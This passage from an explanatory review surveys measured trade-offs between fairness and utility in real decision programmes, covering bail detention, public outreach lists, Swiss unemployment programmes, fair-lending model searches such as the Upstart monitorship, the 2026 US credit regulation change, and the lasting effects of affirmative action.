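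The estimate based only on released defendants was just 1.2 points lower. It could differ from zero because the judges, rather than the algorithm under test, had decided whom to release. The judges had also released 73% of defendants, so relatively few outcomes were missing. *Building Non-Discriminatory Algorithms in Selected Data* (Arnold, Dobbie and Hull, 2024), a later study of the same courts, corrected for the missing outcomes when building the algorithm. This eliminated the disparity between equally risky defendants and made the predictions more accurate. A bank that applies one automated rule to every applicant has no lenient and strict judges to compare, so it would have to vary its leniency deliberately.

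## What has been measured in real programmes

The New York bail studies used records of real decisions, whereas most of the earlier evidence came from simulations. Researchers have measured short-term fairness and utility outside simulation several times. There is much less evidence on long-term fairness, and none of the studies below measured all three in a running programme.

Most of these studies use historical records to work out what another policy would have decided and estimate the result, so nobody's treatment changes and nobody can react to the policy. Live deployments are rarer, but *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness* (Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues, 2017) describes two randomised ones. In Philadelphia, using a risk score reduced the burden on parolees without significantly increasing reoffending. In Virginia, randomly chosen pretrial agencies adopted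 guidelines based on a risk score, and their defendants were released nearly twice as often as those of other agencies. Both experiments tested whether a risk score was useful, but neither measured how much of that usefulness would be lost by adding a fairness rule.

### Bail decisions in Broward County

To estimate that cost, Corbett-Davies and colleagues turned to the records of 3,377 Black and white defendants in Broward County, Florida. They define the utility of a detention rule d as

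u(d, c) = E[ Y · d(X) ] − c · E[ d(X) ]

Here d(X) is the probability of detaining someone with features X, and Y is 1 if that person would commit a violent crime when released. The constant c is the harm of detaining one person, measured in crimes prevented. Utility is highest if the court detains everyone whose risk is above c, whatever their race. Fairness rules such as demographic parity generally require a different cut-off for each group.

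The researchers trained a risk model on the county's data and kept the share of defendants detained at 30%. They then compared three fairness rules with the rule that prevents the most violent crime:

| Detention rates must be equal among | Estimated rise in violent crime | Detainees whom the safest rule would release |
|---|---|---|
| All defendants (demographic parity) | 9% | 17% |
| Defendants who would not commit a violent crime | 7% | 14% |
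| Defendants with a similar number of past convictions | 4% | 10% |

The safest rule detained Black defendants at more than twice the rate of white defendants (40% versus 18%). Among people who did not go on to commit a violent crime, it detained 32% of Black defendants and 14% of white defendants.

These estimates cover only immediate effects, not what detention does to a person's later life. They also count arrests rather than crimes, and they exclude defendants who were not free long enough to show whether they would reoffend, which is the selective labels problem again.

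### Four programmes that offer help

Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani (2020), in *Empirical observation of negligible fairness-accuracy trade-offs in machine learning for public policy*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They studied programmes that can help only a limited number of people and use a model to find those most in need:

| Programme | Places on the list | Groups compared |
|---|---|---|
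| Mental health outreach to people at risk of returning to jail, Kansas | 500 people | Race and ethnicity |
| Housing safety inspections, San Jose | 500 properties | Higher- and lower-income areas |
| Support for likely school dropouts, El Salvador | 10,000 students | Students over the usual age for their grade, and others |
| Advice for school crowdfunding projects, United States | 1,000 projects | Higher- and lower-poverty schools |

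The first three were projects with public agencies. The crowdfunding programme was hypothetical, though its data were real.

Rodolfa and colleagues measured utility as precision, the share of cases on the list that are in need, and fairness using recall, the share of all cases in need that the list includes. Equal recall across groups is known as equal opportunity. They ranked people within each group and chose a cut-off for each group that equalised recall without changing the length of the list. They set these cut-offs on one period's data and tested them on the next period's.

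Without the adjustment, recall was 50% higher for white people than for others in the mental health programme, and the disparity reached 250% in the school dropout programme. The adjustment greatly reduced these disparities, and precision changed by less than one percentage point in every programme. In an early test on the mental health data, the average loss of precision across all candidate models was 0.06 percentage points, or about a third of one person on a list of 500. A rough calculation from the published base rates puts precision at around 50% or higher in each programme, so a loss of one point would mean a price of fairness of about 2% at most.

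San Jose also ran a four-month field trial in 2017, which confirmed that the model predicted violations accurately, but the fairness results all come from historical records.

### Why the two answers differ

Part of the difference arises because the 9% in Broward County is a share of the crimes that still happen, not of the crimes that detention prevents. Suppose that 150 of 1,000 defendants would each commit one violent crime, and that the safest rule detains 300 people, including 90 of those 150. Sixty crimes still happen. A 9% rise adds 5.4, so the fair rule prevents 84.6 crimes instead of 90, a 6% reduction, and precision falls from 30% to 28.2%. That loss is still larger than in the four programmes, where it was almost nothing, but the gap is smaller than the 9% figure suggests.

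The two papers also use different fairness rules. None of the three rules in Broward County requires equal recall, so the papers don't show how much the same requirement would reduce utility in both places.

Capacity may also matter. The court detains 30% of defendants, whereas the school programme reaches about 3% of students and the housing programme about 11% of properties. Rodolfa and colleagues suggest that near the top of a ranking there are many people in need just above and just below the cut-off, so a small shift is enough to equalise recall. Swapping people near the cut-off lowers precision only slightly. Suppose a programme moves 50 of its 500 places to another group, and the people who lose a place are on average 5 percentage points more likely to need help than those who gain one. The list then contains 2.5 fewer people in need, and precision falls by half a percentage point.

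I would expect the cost to rise further down the ranking, and so do they, but this remains a hypothesis.

In the mental health data, precision hardly changed at any list length tested. The researchers expect larger losses where a model predicts much better for one group than for another.

Later work has not established when fairness can be improved with little loss of utility. In the New York study, correcting for missing outcomes improved both fairness and utility, but only because the correction repaired bias in the data.

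### Help for the unemployed in Switzerland

Neither study followed people long enough to see whether the groups ended up better or worse off. Zezulka and Genin (2024) come closer in *From the Fair Distribution of Predictions*, because they measure fairness by later unemployment. Their data cover people who registered as unemployed in Switzerland in 2003. After exclusions, 64,296 people remained, and they used half to fit the models and half to compare policies. In the second half, 43.6% of women and 39.7% of men became long-term unemployed, defined as being out of work for 12 months after the start of a programme.

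The simulation had four steps:

1. Estimate how each of six programmes would affect each person. On average, vocational training and computer courses each cut the risk of long-term unemployment by about 11 percentage points, while job search and employment programmes raised it by 2 to 3 points.
2. Predict each person's risk, with or without a fairness constraint on the predictions.
3. Rank people for places. One policy, modelled on Flanders, puts those at highest risk first. Another, modelled on an Austrian proposal, gives priority to people in the middle of the risk range.
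4. Fill the places in that order, assigning each person either the most effective programme still available or a random one.

The table gives long-term unemployment under the Flemish policy when each person gets the most effective available programme:

| Predictions and capacity | Women | Men | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observed in the records | 43.6% | 39.7% | 3.9 |
| No fairness constraint, existing places | 40.4% | 37.2% | 3.2 |
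| Equal opportunity, existing places | 40.9% | 36.8% | 4.1 |
| No fairness constraint, five times the places | 35.1% | 34.2% | 0.9 |
| Equal opportunity, five times the places | 36.2% | 33.2% | 3.0 |

The constraint widened the gap because women's actual risk was higher than men's. Bringing their predicted risks closer to men's moved them down the list, so they got fewer places in the effective programmes. Demographic parity had a similar effect.

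The table gives little support for Zezulka and Genin's further conclusion that the constraints hinder efforts to reduce overall unemployment. The published averages imply that women make up about 44% of the sample, which puts the overall rate at about 38.6% with or without equal opportunity at existing capacity. In this case, the constraint mostly moved help from women to men and left total utility almost unchanged.

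Without a fairness constraint, the Austrian policy produced the same overall rates as the Flemish one and slightly larger gaps (3.4 points at existing capacity and 1.2 with five times the places). The study does not account for uncertainty in the estimated effects, which matters for differences this small. Choosing the right programme mattered more than the ranking. Compared with random assignment, it lowered overall long-term unemployment by about 1.5 points at existing capacity and 3.7 with five times the places.

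No employment office used these policies. The estimates assume that the records include everything that influenced both the choice of programme and a jobseeker's chances of finding work. They also assume that a programme works equally well when it has five times as many places, which would be wrong if it mainly helps some people take jobs that others would have got.

### How lenders look for a fairer model

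American lenders generally may not use race or sex as an input to a credit model, so they cannot use the group-specific cut-offs in the bail and public-programme studies. Many instead look for a "less discriminatory alternative", a model that performs about as well as the current one but produces smaller differences between groups.

Black, Bogen and colleagues (2026) interviewed 35 engineers, lawyers, regulators and outside specialists about fair lending for *The Fair Lending Model*. Most of those who described a search for fairer models said their firms remove one input at a time and retrain the model. A few firms build thousands of candidates and pick the fairest one whose performance is within 1–2% of the best. Others accept almost no loss of performance. One interviewee described modellers who treat a change of 0.000001 in a standard accuracy measure as meaningful, although some firms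 let a model's performance deteriorate by 2.5% or 5% before they retrain it.

The best-documented case is Upstart, an American online lending platform. In 2020 it agreed with two advocacy groups to let the law firm Relman Colfax monitor its lending model. Relman Colfax looked for alternative models whenever a group's approval rate was less than 90% of the comparison group's and the difference was statistically significant. The approval rate for Black applicants was below that threshold, according to the firm's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2022).

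The monitor then had to decide how much accuracy an alternative could lose. Upstart measures accuracy with an error score, and the current model's average score had a standard error of 10 points. Relman Colfax argued that Upstart already accepts this much uncertainty when it deploys a model, so an alternative within 10 points should count as accurate enough. With more test samples, the margin would have been closer to 5 points.

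To see whether such differences matter in use, the monitor trained a simplified baseline and a less discriminatory alternative on loans made before December 2018:

| Loans used for the test | Extra error of the alternative |
|---|---|
| Held-out loans from 2014–2018 | 8.9 points |
| Loans from early 2019 | 0.4 points |

The alternative would have met a 10-point limit but not a 5-point one. On later loans it was almost as accurate as the baseline, and it did better on two of the five parts into which the monitor divided those loans. However, the monitor used data up to early 2021 to choose which inputs to remove, so the later loans helped shape the alternative they were used to test. Like most lending data, the records also cover only people who received loans. The formula for the error score is confidential, so outsiders cannot convert 10 points into lost profit.

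Upstart adopted nearly all of the monitor's recommendations but rejected this standard, arguing that it would reduce accuracy too much. The disagreement was still unresolved in the final report, Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2024), which warns that lenders may rarely or never adopt an alternative model if it must exactly match the current model's score. Upstart proposed its own alternative and claimed that it could substantially reduce approval disparities, but the monitor did not validate the claim.

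A lender willing to search for a less discriminatory model still has to decide when to stop. *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025) proposes that a firm keep training models as long as the expected reduction in disparity is large enough to justify another attempt. However, a model that looks fairer during the search may not stay fairer. *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* (2024) found that some search methods produced reductions that carried over to new data, while in other tests the reduction on new data was not statistically significant. A lender acting in good faith can therefore reject a model that later turns out to be less discriminatory than the one it chose.

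### The legal position in the United States

The legal reason to search has become weaker. On April 22, 2026, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau published a rule that removes disparate impact from Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. According to the law firm Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* (2026), the bureau had never before said that the act does not authorise disparate impact claims. The bureau received about 64,500 comments, most of them opposed, and adopted the rule as proposed.

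The rule takes effect on July 21, 2026. It also restricts special-purpose credit programmes, which lenders use to extend credit to underserved groups. The National Consumer Law Center argues in *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B* (2026) that the rule practically eliminates for-profit programmes of this kind.

A regulation cannot settle what the act itself means. Black and colleagues note that courts have consistently read the act as prohibiting disparate impact, and another law firm, Greenberg Traurig, considers it unclear whether courts will accept the bureau's new reading (*CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards*, 2026). In October 2026, six months after the bureau published the rule, the two community organisations represented by the National Consumer Law Center sued over its changes to the regulation.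 The rule does not change the text of the Fair Housing Act, a separate law that covers mortgages.

Lenders may cut back their searches even if the courts keep the older reading. People interviewed by Black and colleagues said that regulators' examinations drove this work more than the threat of lawsuits did. One lawyer said that the firm would not review its models for fairness at all without the legal risk.

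### Whether the effects of a rule outlast it

The best evidence on whether a fairness rule's effects last after regulators withdraw it concerns hiring rules, not learned decision policies. Miller (2017), in *The Persistent Effect of Temporary Affirmative Action*, studied Executive Order 11246, which required firms with sizeable federal contracts to make a good-faith effort to employ minorities in proportion to their share of the qualified local workforce. Because firms often gain and lose contracts, Miller could follow workplaces as they came under the rule and left it between 1978 and 2004.

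The Black share of a workplace's employees rose by an average of 0.8 percentage points in the five years after the workplace first came under the rule, and by another 0.8 points in the five years after the rule stopped applying. Miller found little sign that firms were merely preparing for their next contract, since the effect lasted just as well in firms that never won another one.

Miller favours the explanation that the rule led employers to invest in better ways of assessing applicants, such as job tests and trained personnel staff, which remained useful afterwards. In Hu and Chen's theory, a temporary rule instead works by improving a group's reputation and lowering the cost of education. The study doesn't test that theory, because a rule that applies to one employer and not its neighbour should hardly affect workers' decisions about education. It doesn't measure profits either. Firms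 kept the new hiring practices, and Miller infers from this that the practices paid off.

The result may not hold for later periods. *Is Affirmative Action in Employment Still Effective in the 21st Century?*, a Census Bureau working paper, used a design based on Miller's with data from 2000 to 2014. It found no effect on hiring or employment shares for any minority group. Older research on court-ordered hiring quotas in police departments, which Miller cites, found that the gains lasted after the quotas ended but stopped growing.

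### Which measurements are missing

| Study | Evidence | Short-term fairness | Long-term fairness | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corbett-Davies and colleagues | Historical records | Detention rates | Not measured | Violent crime |
| Rodolfa and colleagues | Historical records | Recall | Not measured | Precision |
| Zezulka and Genin | Policies simulated on historical records | Constraints on predictions | Gap in long-term unemployment, one round | Overall long-term unemployment |
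| Relman Colfax | Live approval rates; alternatives tested on records | Approval rates | Not measured | Prediction error |
| Miller | A real hiring rule | Not measured | Black share of employees over many years | Not measured |

To fill in a whole row from a live programme, researchers would need to follow the same people through several rounds of decisions, including those the programme refused. They would also need data on the decision-maker's gains and a comparison group under a different policy. A lender's own files lack most of this, and many American lenders don't record applicants' race but estimate it from surnames and addresses.
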